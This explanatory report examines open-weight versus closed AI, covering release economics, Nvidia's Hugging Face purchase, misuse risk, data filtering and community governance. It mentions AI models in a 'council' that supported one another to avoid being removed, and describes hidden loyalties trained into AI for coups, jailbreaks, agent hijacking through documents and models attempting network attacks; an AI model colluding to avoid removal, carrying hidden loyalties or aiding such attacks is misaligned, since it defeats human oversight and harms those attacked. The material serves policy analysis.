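Leaders publish more selectively. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and its closed flagship, GPT-5, two days later. Epoch AI scores them at 141 and 150 on its capabilities index. That gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months later. OpenAI could therefore release a useful model without giving up its lead. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* also cites observers who noticed that AI companies became more secretive at about the time their models became worth selling.

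Although a company can't recall model weights it has already published, it can keep its next model closed. Meta built much of its reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through the company's own service. Voluntary release is therefore least dependable for frontier models, which are the ones companies would have to share to slow the race.

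*Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, criticises the wider claim that openness spreads power. It argues that even when models are open, a few large companies still control the computing power and other resources needed to build and run AI on a large scale. *AI and the Commons* (2024), by Open Future, a European organisation that supports openness, largely agrees. It uses the phrase "paradox of open" to describe how openness can both challenge concentrated power and help create it.

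If ten companies publish equally good models, none of them can charge much for its own. But everyone who uses those models still needs chips or rented computers, so the profit moves to the companies that supply the hardware. Open Future still thinks openness is worth keeping, and wants governments to pay for public computing power and shared data so that users depend less on large companies.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

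Nvidia is the clearest example of a company that profits from other people's open models. Its biggest customers include closed developers, several of which are designing their own chips to depend on it less. People who download open models usually run them on Nvidia's chips, so a strong supply of these models protects its sales (Fortune, August 2026). Nvidia has also invested tens of billions of dollars in its own open models.

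On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face, the website where most developers find and share open models, for $12.93 billion. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push into the software and tools that AI developers depend on. According to The Next Web (2026), the site hosts three million models and Nvidia calls itself its largest contributor. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue, who has called concentrated power the biggest risk in AI, said the site needed more computing power and support.

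Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face neutral. HotHardware's *It's Official* reports that this includes letting developers choose any chips, cloud provider or software for running their models. The promise rules out requiring Nvidia's chips, but the site could still favor them in subtler ways. After the announcement, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that developers might design models for Nvidia's hardware because those models would be the easiest to launch on Hugging Face. Every model could then remain free to download but work best on Nvidia's products.

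The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental point of distribution for AI, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet judge how it will run the site.

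Even a neutral Nvidia would have little reason to want a slower race, because it sells chips both to closed developers and to people who run open models, and gains when any of them buys more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips. He also describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Dario Amodei as having opposed each other all year over open-source AI. An industry letter quoted in Fortune's September article lists faster innovation among the benefits of open models. Faster innovation may be a good reason to support open models, but in Gan's model, complete sharing has the opposite effect.

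### A law requiring open weights

If companies share only when it suits them, a law could require them to share. Jake Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, proposed such a law on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Under this law, Anthropic would have had to publish Claude Fable's weights on the day of its launch. Models used only internally would be exempt.

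Gold thinks other rules for slowing AI will end in regulatory capture, because few people outside the frontier companies understand the details well enough to write them. A duty to publish weights is much simpler. Anybody could download the model and compare its answers with those of the paid service to check whether the company had complied.

The law could slow development by making new models less profitable. On launch day, other firms could sell access to the same model for little more than the cost of running it, without having paid to train it. Investors would then have less reason to finance the next training run. Free models already have this effect, but it is weaker because they lag months behind the newest models. The law would eliminate that lag.

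However, the exemption for internal models leaves a large gap. A company could keep its best model to itself, use it to build a better one, and sell the software or scientific discoveries its models produced. Selling a model's work instead of access to the model would be an obvious way around the law, although Gold says there would be "nothing in it to game or dodge". Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a model sold privately to 200 banks counted as offered to the public. The race might then move inside the companies, where outsiders know least about it and where Fudenberg and Koh find restraint hardest to maintain.

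The law would also leave out much of what companies compete over, since they would have to publish weights but could keep their training methods and unfinished research secret. Foreign developers could immediately download every American model without having to publish anything themselves. The law would also make dangerous models available to criminals, a drawback that needs weighing separately.

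A law requiring AI developers to share their models might not weaken the largest companies. Google can earn money from advertising and renting out computers even if its models are free, and Amazon could rent out computers to run other companies' models. Anthropic depends far more on selling access to its own models, and a start-up might have nothing else to sell. A law meant to prevent regulatory capture could therefore leave the industry to companies that own data centres, which would be consistent with the paradox of open.

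A law closer to Gan's ideal would also cover internal research and make companies publish each capability finding immediately. Checking that they held nothing back would require outsiders with access to their unpublished work, much like the embedded evaluators whom Gold distrusts. The same outsiders could instead enforce a common limit on capability research. In Gan's model, that would slow companies just as much, and it wouldn't give their findings to foreign rivals.

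## What open release does to misuse, defence and oversight

Gold's proposed law would make every commercial model downloadable, including any that could help criminals. The added danger depends on what criminals could already do without them. Downloadable models also help people who look for faults in AI systems or defend computer networks.

### What changes when the weights are public

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch how customers use it, suspend an account, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. It gives up most of that control when it publishes the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) explains that a developer can ask websites to stop offering the files but can't recall the copies people already have. The developer also can't see what people do with a copy on their own computers, and anyone who runs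 the model themselves can remove its safeguards.

Some control remains in practice after an open release. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from a hosting company, which knows what models it runs and could help to monitor them. This offers little protection against a criminal group with its own computers.

A safety test is most useful before a model's weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills and released their results on 23 July. A worrying result could still have changed Moonshot's plan, though four days is little time to act.

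### How much risk a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging every release by its marginal risk. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia, for example, adds almost no risk, even if the facts sound alarming. OpenAI relies on the same idea in its clause about rivals.

The measured effect of an open release on misuse depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year with ordinary tools, 130 if they can also misuse closed models, and 150 if they can download an open model as well. The open model adds 20 attacks if closed models are already available, while open and closed models together add 50 compared with ordinary tools alone. People who quote different figures for the same release may be using different baselines.

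The method has six steps, and automated hacking is a good test case because the evidence has changed so much since 2024.

The first step is to name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. "Hacking" is too broad, because finding a flaw in software, turning it into a working attack, and moving through a company's network are separate tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Kapoor and colleagues analysed the search for flaws, while the government tests of 2026 mostly measure the other two tasks.

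Even without open models, attackers have long had free tools that automate part of the work, and they need only one flaw, whereas defenders have to deal with all of them. Companies respond by layering their defences, so that getting past one doesn't expose everything, and by paying outsiders who report flaws.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws, and they judged the marginal risk low. Open models have since become much better at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests.

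In one test, models tried to build attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious result. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

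The other test was the simulated attack on a company network that AISI had already used on GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

One success in ten attempts is a very rough measurement, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But even a low rate can matter when attempts are easy to repeat. At a 10 percent success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

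The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its designers had built in. A real network might stop an attacker long before the tenth try. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

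Closed models are less secure than they may seem. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Closed developers can monitor their customers, but criminals and security professionals both look for flaws, so it is hard to tell them apart.

The fifth step is to assess how easily people can defend themselves against the new risk. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws, and they know their own systems better than an intruder does. Those with access to the best closed models also have a head start, since the best open models trail them by some months. A large bank may use that time well, but a small firm that installs updates twice a year probably won't. Kimi K3 can already attack small, weakly defended networks of this kind.

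In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that improving models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The first assumption still looks reasonable for large organisations. The second is much less certain now, because closed models became much better at hacking in April 2026 and open models may match them within months.

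The 2024 judgement of low risk therefore shouldn't be applied to the newest open models. But the tests measure what these models can do in a laboratory, not how many extra attacks they have caused. Some other threats have already caused clear harm. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users had already made vast numbers of them with open models and good defences were hard to find.

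A review of seven earlier studies of misuse found that six had left out at least part of the analysis. None of those six could therefore show on its own that open models had made society less safe, though the gaps didn't make the studies wrong.

Assessing marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model. The method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also left out scenarios in which AI takes control from people. Comparing each release only with the one before can also understate the cumulative risk. If every new open model raised the number of successful attacks by 10 percent, each increase would look modest, but seven releases would nearly double the number.

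### What governments have found in open models

CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models. In the table, Cybench and CTF-Archive are sets of hacking exercises, and DeepSeek's result on CTF-Archive is estimated from part of the set. The overall level given for DeepSeek V4 comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Model | Assessed | Overall level | Hacking result |
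|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Behind leading US models | 40% on Cybench (GPT-5: 73.5%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models | About 32% on CTF-Archive (GPT-5.5: 70.5%) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, from six months earlier | 39.3% on CTF-Archive (GPT-5.5: 70.5%) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Tested only on hacking | Full control of the target on 0 of 41 flaws (best closed models: 20) |

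CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a criminal purpose, and well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten attack-building exercises CAISI gave it without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

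GLM-5.2 did better at resisting attacks on its users. None of the publicly known methods for hijacking an AI agent through emails, calendar entries or documents worked on it. This protection is still useful after the weights are published, because a user who wants a secure assistant has no reason to remove it.

The extent of misuse also depends on how many people use a model. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point. Low demand limits widespread misuse, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe, since a capable attacker needs only one copy.

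CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, compared with 7 percent in English. CAISI is an American agency with an obvious interest in finding such faults in Chinese products, but other researchers can download the model and check its findings.

According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. The report therefore recommends measures beyond the models themselves, including stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. These measures would also help against misuse of closed models.

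### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If developers can't rely on safeguards after release, they can try to keep a model from ever learning the most dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with certain biology documents removed. The removed material was a relatively harmless stand-in for knowledge that might help someone build a biological weapon.

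The filter works in two stages. A quick search passes any document with fewer than two terms from a list, and nearly 92 percent of the main training text passed at this stage. A small AI classifier then screens the rest to determine what to remove. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model.

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For most of the main filtered models' training, the filter removed every document that the search had flagged, about 8 percent of the total, without using the classifier. In the final phase, one model's data was filtered the same way. For the other, the classifier identified harmless documents to keep, so only about 5 percent were removed.

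Measuring what a model doesn't know was difficult. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model couldn't compare the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no decline.

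The filtered models still lacked most knowledge of the missing subject after up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. That is more than ten times the resistance of the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, which matters because companies often adapt open models for harmless purposes.

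However, 300 million tokens is less than 0.06 percent of what the models originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do that much further training could probably do more for little extra money. They think good material on the subject would be harder to get than computing power. The relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost their makers more than $200,000 to create.

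Filtering also can't stop a model from using a document that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. A separate safeguard that disrupts the processing of harmful material made them worse at using such passages, but none of the defences tested withstood supplied documents combined with further training. This may matter less for information that is easy to find, since a person who can find the right document could also read it.

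An attempt to go further by teaching the models false biology largely failed. It often raised their test scores, perhaps because the invented documents made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

These were small models that couldn't compete with others of their size, and a knowledge test can't show whether someone could build a weapon. Later research suggests that filtering could work at larger scales. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual pieces of text, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more filtering reduced its ability in the unwanted field. But even the largest of these models is tiny compared with a frontier model.

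In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that pushes a model away from a subject, using medical knowledge as the example. For a model with a billion parameters, relearning the subject took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. This doesn't mean that nobody could recover the knowledge.

Developers could also use filtering to make two versions of a model, a filtered one for everyone and a fully capable one for trusted users. Rathi and Radford find that a developer could restore the missing knowledge fairly efficiently, while an outsider would still find it expensive. Medical researchers could then keep access to abilities that would be risky to publish. Filtering is less clearly useful against hacking, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming knowledge, which customers want.

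Specialised biology tools may need such protection most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes 23 percent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open-source, so about one in seven of the best tools is both risky and open. Only 3 percent of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Results from language models may not carry over to these tools. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work hadn't shown how well filtering resists tampering in models trained on biological data, or whether this changes with model size.

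The technique also has a political risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a filter able to remove a dangerous subject can also remove a viewpoint. Someone who manipulated a widely used public dataset could influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Manipulation would be easier to detect if developers published a list of what they removed and why, but a detailed list might guide people to the dangerous material.

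### What outsiders can do with the weights

O'Brien and colleagues' study shows why safety researchers want access to weights. They have to change a model to test whether its safeguards last, and a company selling closed access may not allow that. The team published models trained on filtered and unfiltered text so that others could study the effects of the filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues also benefited from another team's openness, which let them test models that team had trained on text filtered for toxic content. Unlike their own biology-filtered models, these did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive. The result is also a warning for closed developers, several of whom say they filter their data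 but publish few details.

O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 study of models' internal workings, in which Jain and colleagues found that additional training usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. A closed model that refuses a request may therefore still be able to answer it, so an attacker who steals its weights could get more from it than its public behaviour suggests.

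Open weights also let auditors work without the developer's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers that it controlled. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly, then ran its own tests. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's programming ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private programming test, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also reported results on the model's hacking skills and safeguards, about which Z.ai had published nothing.

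Independent testers can also examine closed models, but usually on the company's terms. To measure the full hacking ability of American models, CAISI needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. The testers who complained to Axios about short deadlines and limits on requests would have faced neither with a downloaded model, though they would have had to pay for the computers to run it.

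Researchers can't check everything with a model's weights alone. Without the training data, they can't easily tell whether the model picked up a bias from its sources or added to it, or whether the data included the answers to a test. Tests of a downloaded copy may also give different results from tests of the developer's own service, which can have extra safeguards.

Open models appeal to defenders mainly because of privacy. A hospital can run a model on its own computers to look for weaknesses in its network, without sending confidential records or details of its security to another company. A model that will build a test attack is useful because an engineer often needs to know whether a flaw is really dangerous before shutting down a system to repair it. GLM-5.2 helps with such work, which is convenient for the engineer but also means that its safeguards against criminals are weak.

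Kapoor and colleagues describe some early defensive uses of language models. Researchers used one to improve OSS-Fuzz, a tool that finds flaws by feeding programs unexpected inputs, and Google used others to explain what suspicious files do. Closed models can do this work too, so only part of the benefit depends on publishing weights. Publishing them benefits most the organisations that can't share their data or afford the leading services.

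Open weights also make users less dependent on one supplier. Companies regularly retire closed models, which can stop scientists from repeating an experiment and force businesses to rebuild their products. Governments can also interrupt access, as the 2026 order to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. A downloaded model keeps working in all these cases because nobody can recall it, though that is also the main danger of publishing it.

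When everybody relies on one model, a single fault can also affect them all at once. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that threatened a huge number of computers because they used similar processors. Open models may reduce the danger, since people can adapt them in different ways. But if thousands of products use copies of one popular open model, they may still share its faults, and the developer can't repair all the copies. Resilience requires several independently built models, some of which can be closed.

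### When one developer's mistake is enough

Even if every developer weighs these benefits and risks carefully, some will get the answer wrong. Suppose that several developers each have a model too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of developers.

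If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 percent for five developers and 64 percent for 20. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can occur whenever any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. The decision then depends on whoever has the most favourable opinion of the action, even if the group's average opinion is accurate.

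The curse doesn't require greed. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits on his land in Australia, reportedly because he thought they would do little harm and provide "a touch of home". Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but one person's decision was enough, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. If the hope of gaining users raised each developer's chance of a wrong decision from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of five developers decides wrongly would rise from 23 to 41 percent. Once one developer has published, the others can use OpenAI's argument that matching a careless rival adds little risk.

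The formula overstates the danger if developers tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 relied entirely on the same test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a dangerous release would stay at 5 percent. A mix of shared and independent judgements is more realistic. If each occurs half of the time, the chance is about 35 percent for 20 developers and 14 percent for five.

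Developers could also agree to decide together whether to release a model. The table compares three rules for five developers who each have a 5 percent chance of misjudging any model. A misjudgement could lead them to publish a dangerous model or hold back a safe and useful one. "Partly shared" means they share one judgement half the time.

| Rule for publishing | Dangerous model gets out, independent | Safe model held back, independent | Dangerous model gets out, partly shared | Safe model held back, partly shared |
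|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can publish | 23% | Almost 0% | 14% | 2.5% |
| A majority must agree | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Any one developer can veto | Almost 0% | 23% | 2.5% | 14% |

A shared veto nearly eliminates dangerous releases when judgements are independent, but it also lets one mistaken member block a safe release. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and compare it with the vetoes of permanent members of the UN Security Council. A veto may still be the better rule if a wrong release could be a catastrophe and a wrong refusal would only deprive people of some useful software. Majority voting works very well when people judge independently, but much less well when they share the same mistakes. Using different testers with different methods could therefore protect people more than adding another voter who reads the same test results.

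All these rules work only if developers accept them. If 15 of the 20 developers agreed to a majority vote and five ignored it, those five alone would bring the chance of a dangerous release back to about 23 percent. A leak or theft has the same effect as one more developer ignoring the rule.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that, without an agreement, a developer should ask what it would mean if it were the only one in favour of publishing, and demand stronger evidence as the number of others who could publish grows. In one version of their model, the only developer able to publish should do so if it expects any benefit. When four developers could each publish, a developer should do so only if the benefit it expects is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

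Scientists have shown this kind of restraint before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced safety guidelines in February 1975. But the researchers were a fairly small professional community, while AI developers are commercial rivals in several countries.

The strongest evidence against this advice is that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, discusses their admission that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues offer two explanations: successes may be easier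 to remember than failures, and people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, so that acting alone corrected that bias. Neither explanation proves that conformity would have been better. But releasing a harmful model leaves much less room to learn from a mistake than most acts of dissent do, because anyone can copy the model for ever.

It also matters who votes on open release. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) warns that conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful, and gives the example of a criminal cartel whose members learn to cooperate better. If only frontier developers voted, they could vote to keep models closed for profit. That would be harder if the people affected by a release also had a vote. But those people may not know enough about a model's dangers to judge it, and some of the information they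 would need may be too dangerous to share.

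## The argument for community governance and its objections

Supporters of community governance argue that a few companies hold too much power over a technology that affects everyone, and that the people affected have a right to help make decisions about it. They also argue that these people notice harms that developers miss, and that groups without a profit motive have less reason to race.

### AI as a commons

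Kostakis and Tympas support their case for an AI commons with a warning from the 1990s. Volunteers who wrote free software, such as the GNU/Linux operating system, hoped it would spread power more evenly. Large technology companies built their businesses on it, while many of the volunteers earned nothing directly. To stop AI from going the same way, Kostakis and Tympas propose four foundations:

- **Open source:** researchers and citizens can examine models and look for problems.
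- **Public funding:** money goes directly to communities that maintain useful tools, and pays for shared computing cooperatives and training.
- **Democratic control:** open processes replace closed company boards, and the law recognises community ownership and lets communities control how their data train models.
- **Social ownership:** communities own the tools and infrastructure, and workers and affected groups decide as equals alongside governments.

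These foundations can conflict. A community that controls its data may decide not to share them freely, as Te Hiku Media did with its recordings of te reo. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that a dataset can be fully open and still violate a community's authority over it. If openness is compulsory, the community loses the power to make one of its most important decisions. Public funding also gives power to the funder, who can threaten to stop paying.

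### Power in a few hands

Kostakis and Tympas argue that whoever controls the data, computing power and expertise behind AI also sets its objectives, and that those objectives influence who gets a job, a loan or medical care. The most extreme danger is that somebody uses this control to seize a country.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how AI could be used to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has traditionally needed the help of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Suppose that a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 87 percent. If AI systems do the work of 90 of them, that chance falls to 18 percent.

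Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace officials or soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, weapons and cyberattacks.

One objection is that AI companies already face checks from rivals, customers and governments. But Davidson and his co-authors worry about heads of state and military officers as well as company leaders. Handing control of AI to a government could help a president stay in office illegally.

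The danger is therefore a good reason to have several independent checks, but it doesn't show that communities should own AI. Davidson et al. recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities. Courts and legislatures could provide some of these checks. Publishing a model's weights would also end exclusive access, but it would lead to more misuse, and someone with a million chips could still run far more copies of the model than someone with a hundred.

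### Who has a claim to decide

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its effects. It compares AI with a local school, which residents should have a say in running because its decisions affect them most. AI affects people far beyond any one town, so local government can't give all of them a say.

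But being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to make it. A new bakery may ruin the one next door, yet few people think the older bakery has a right to veto it. General-purpose AI affects so many people in small ways that nobody could organise a vote on every decision about it.

The best reply is that the claim grows stronger when the harm is severe and people can't avoid it. The older bakery can change its prices, but someone who dies from an engineered virus had no way to opt out of the decision that made it possible. This reply supports a public say over catastrophic risks and over systems that decide who receives welfare or medical treatment, but gives the public much less claim to set the price of a subscription. Cohen and Suzor similarly say that different decisions should be open to different groups (*Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, 2024).

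The *Harvard Law Review* chapter also infers from the debate over open-source AI that people want AI to have a democratic future. This inference is weak because much of the debate takes place among developers, companies and researchers. Even people who value open software may want it mainly because it is cheap and easy to change.

### What affected people notice

Lina Srivastava argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that AI governance should give more weight to the communities AI directly harms. Most of the evidence that local knowledge improves decisions comes from outside AI. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* cites research showing that involving residents made water and sanitation projects in Brazilian cities more effective and reduced corruption. Community participation also improved irrigation in Taiwan. Local people can contribute knowledge that would be very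 expensive for outsiders to gather.

In Australia's "robodebt" scheme, an example closer to AI, the government used automated comparisons of income records to demand repayment of welfare benefits, often wrongly. Cohen and Suzor describe how complaints, a whistleblower, social media campaigns, press coverage, class actions and official inquiries exposed the scheme's errors and illegality. The people who received false debts knew something was wrong, but they needed journalists, courts and watchdogs to make the government respond.

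Kostakis and Tympas use the smaller example of the YouTuber PewDiePie, who set up a "council" of AI models that answered questions and voted for the best answer. He told the models that he would remove any that got too few votes, and they began to support one another even when this produced worse answers. Because he controlled the whole system, he could see the problem and fix it by switching to simpler models. The example supports letting outsiders inspect AI, but it offers little evidence about shared decisions, since he made them all himself. A company with full access to its own models could have done the same.

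Local knowledge helps least with disasters that haven't happened yet. Someone who receives a false debt notice can check it against their own payslips, but finding out whether a model could help build a biological weapon takes specialised tests. Affected people can still help decide how much risk is acceptable once experts have estimated it.

### Whether groups without shareholders race less

Kostakis and Tympas blame profit-seeking for the size and energy use of today's leading models, and say that smaller, specialised models can match larger ones. They assert that profit guides the companies' choices but don't test whether removing the profit motive would slow a race. No study seems to compare how much commercial and non-commercial developers cut safety work when they compete.

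The theory only partly supports this claim. Removing investors could reduce the prize for winning, but teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut safety because they don't want a rival to win, whatever their reason. The Manhattan Project had no shareholders, yet it put speed ahead of safety.

A non-commercial developer also needs money for computers, and whoever supplies that money gains influence. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Cohen and Suzor note that the board never gave clear, persuasive reasons for its decision. Staff threatened to resign and investors pushed for his return, and Microsoft was the most visible source of financial pressure. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it depended on staff and investors who wanted him back. He returned, and most of the board left.

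Supporters can reply that most communities have no reason to enter the frontier race. A group that builds speech recognition for its own language gains nothing by beating OpenAI to a more powerful model. That is true, but frontier companies would keep racing. To slow them, community governance would have to change decisions inside those companies or take away enough of their customers to make winning less profitable.

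Shared ownership among rivals could weaken a race more directly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for AI companies, describes how the payment network Visa began as a cooperative of banks. Its founder, Dee Hock, persuaded Bank of America to give up sole control of its credit card system so that other banks would trust it. If frontier developers jointly owned their most advanced models, none could use them to get ahead of the others. But a jointly owned developer could become a cartel, and Visa's cardholders had no ownership of the network. A cooperative can also lose the structure that made it useful, as Visa did when it later switched to ownership by ordinary investors.

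### Ostrom's rules for lasting commons

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people will ruin any resource they share. Suppose ten herders use one pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $200 of damage to the grass. The owner bears only $20 of that damage, so every herder keeps adding cows.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many real communities avoid this outcome. She studied irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and mountain pastures, some of which people had managed together for centuries. Hardin's pasture was open to anyone, while these communities had members and rules. Ostrom identified eight principles that long-lasting commons tend to share. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) explains them in evolutionary terms, as ways to make cooperation more likely to succeed within a group.

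*Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (Linåker and Runeson, 2022) applies the principles to open data, using Wikipedia and the website software Drupal for comparison. The table applies them to two kinds of AI resource: a dataset that a community keeps on its own servers and a model that anyone can download.

| Ostrom's principle | Community dataset | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The community can list who has access | Anyone can become a user |
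| Rules that suit local conditions and balance benefits with contributions | Members can ask users to contribute data, work or money | Companies can profit without contributing |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Members can vote on new uses | A vote can change the next version, but not existing copies |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Staff can check access records | Nobody can see what people do on their own computers |
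| Penalties that increase with the offence | The community can warn, suspend or remove a user | The community can sue people it identifies, but can't take back every copy |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Members can use a local panel | Users may be anonymous or live abroad |
| Government respect for the right to organise | A trust or cooperative has legal standing | A foundation has standing too, but little control over users |
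| Several layers of governance for larger systems | Local groups can form a federation | Project members can join one, but users can ignore it |

The community dataset fits the principles much better, because the community can still refuse access as long as it keeps the data on its own servers. Once it sends somebody a complete copy, the dataset has many of the problems of a downloadable model.

Garrido-Merchán is less optimistic about data cooperatives, in which members pool personal data and share the proceeds. He judges them weak at monitoring members at scale and at imposing graduated penalties. A cooperative with 50 members may know who broke a rule, but one with five million needs inspectors and automated checks. Penalties are weak in nearly all the AI commons he examines. For example, when hospitals jointly train a model without exchanging patient records, they often have no way to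 penalize a hospital that sends corrupted updates except to expel it.

Garrido-Merchán also rates the BLOOM model as strong on boundaries and monitoring, but he is mainly assessing how its builders organised and documented their work. The table only seems to contradict him, because it concerns the people who use a model afterwards, and good documentation can't show what they do with it. He presents his ratings as a judgement, not as measurements.

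A larger difference between AI and a fishery is who suffers when somebody breaks the rules. If one fisher takes too many fish, the others catch fewer, so they have a strong reason to watch each other. If someone uses a shared model to attack a hospital in another country, the model's other users may lose nothing, so even perfect rules for sharing it wouldn't give them the same reason to prevent the attack.

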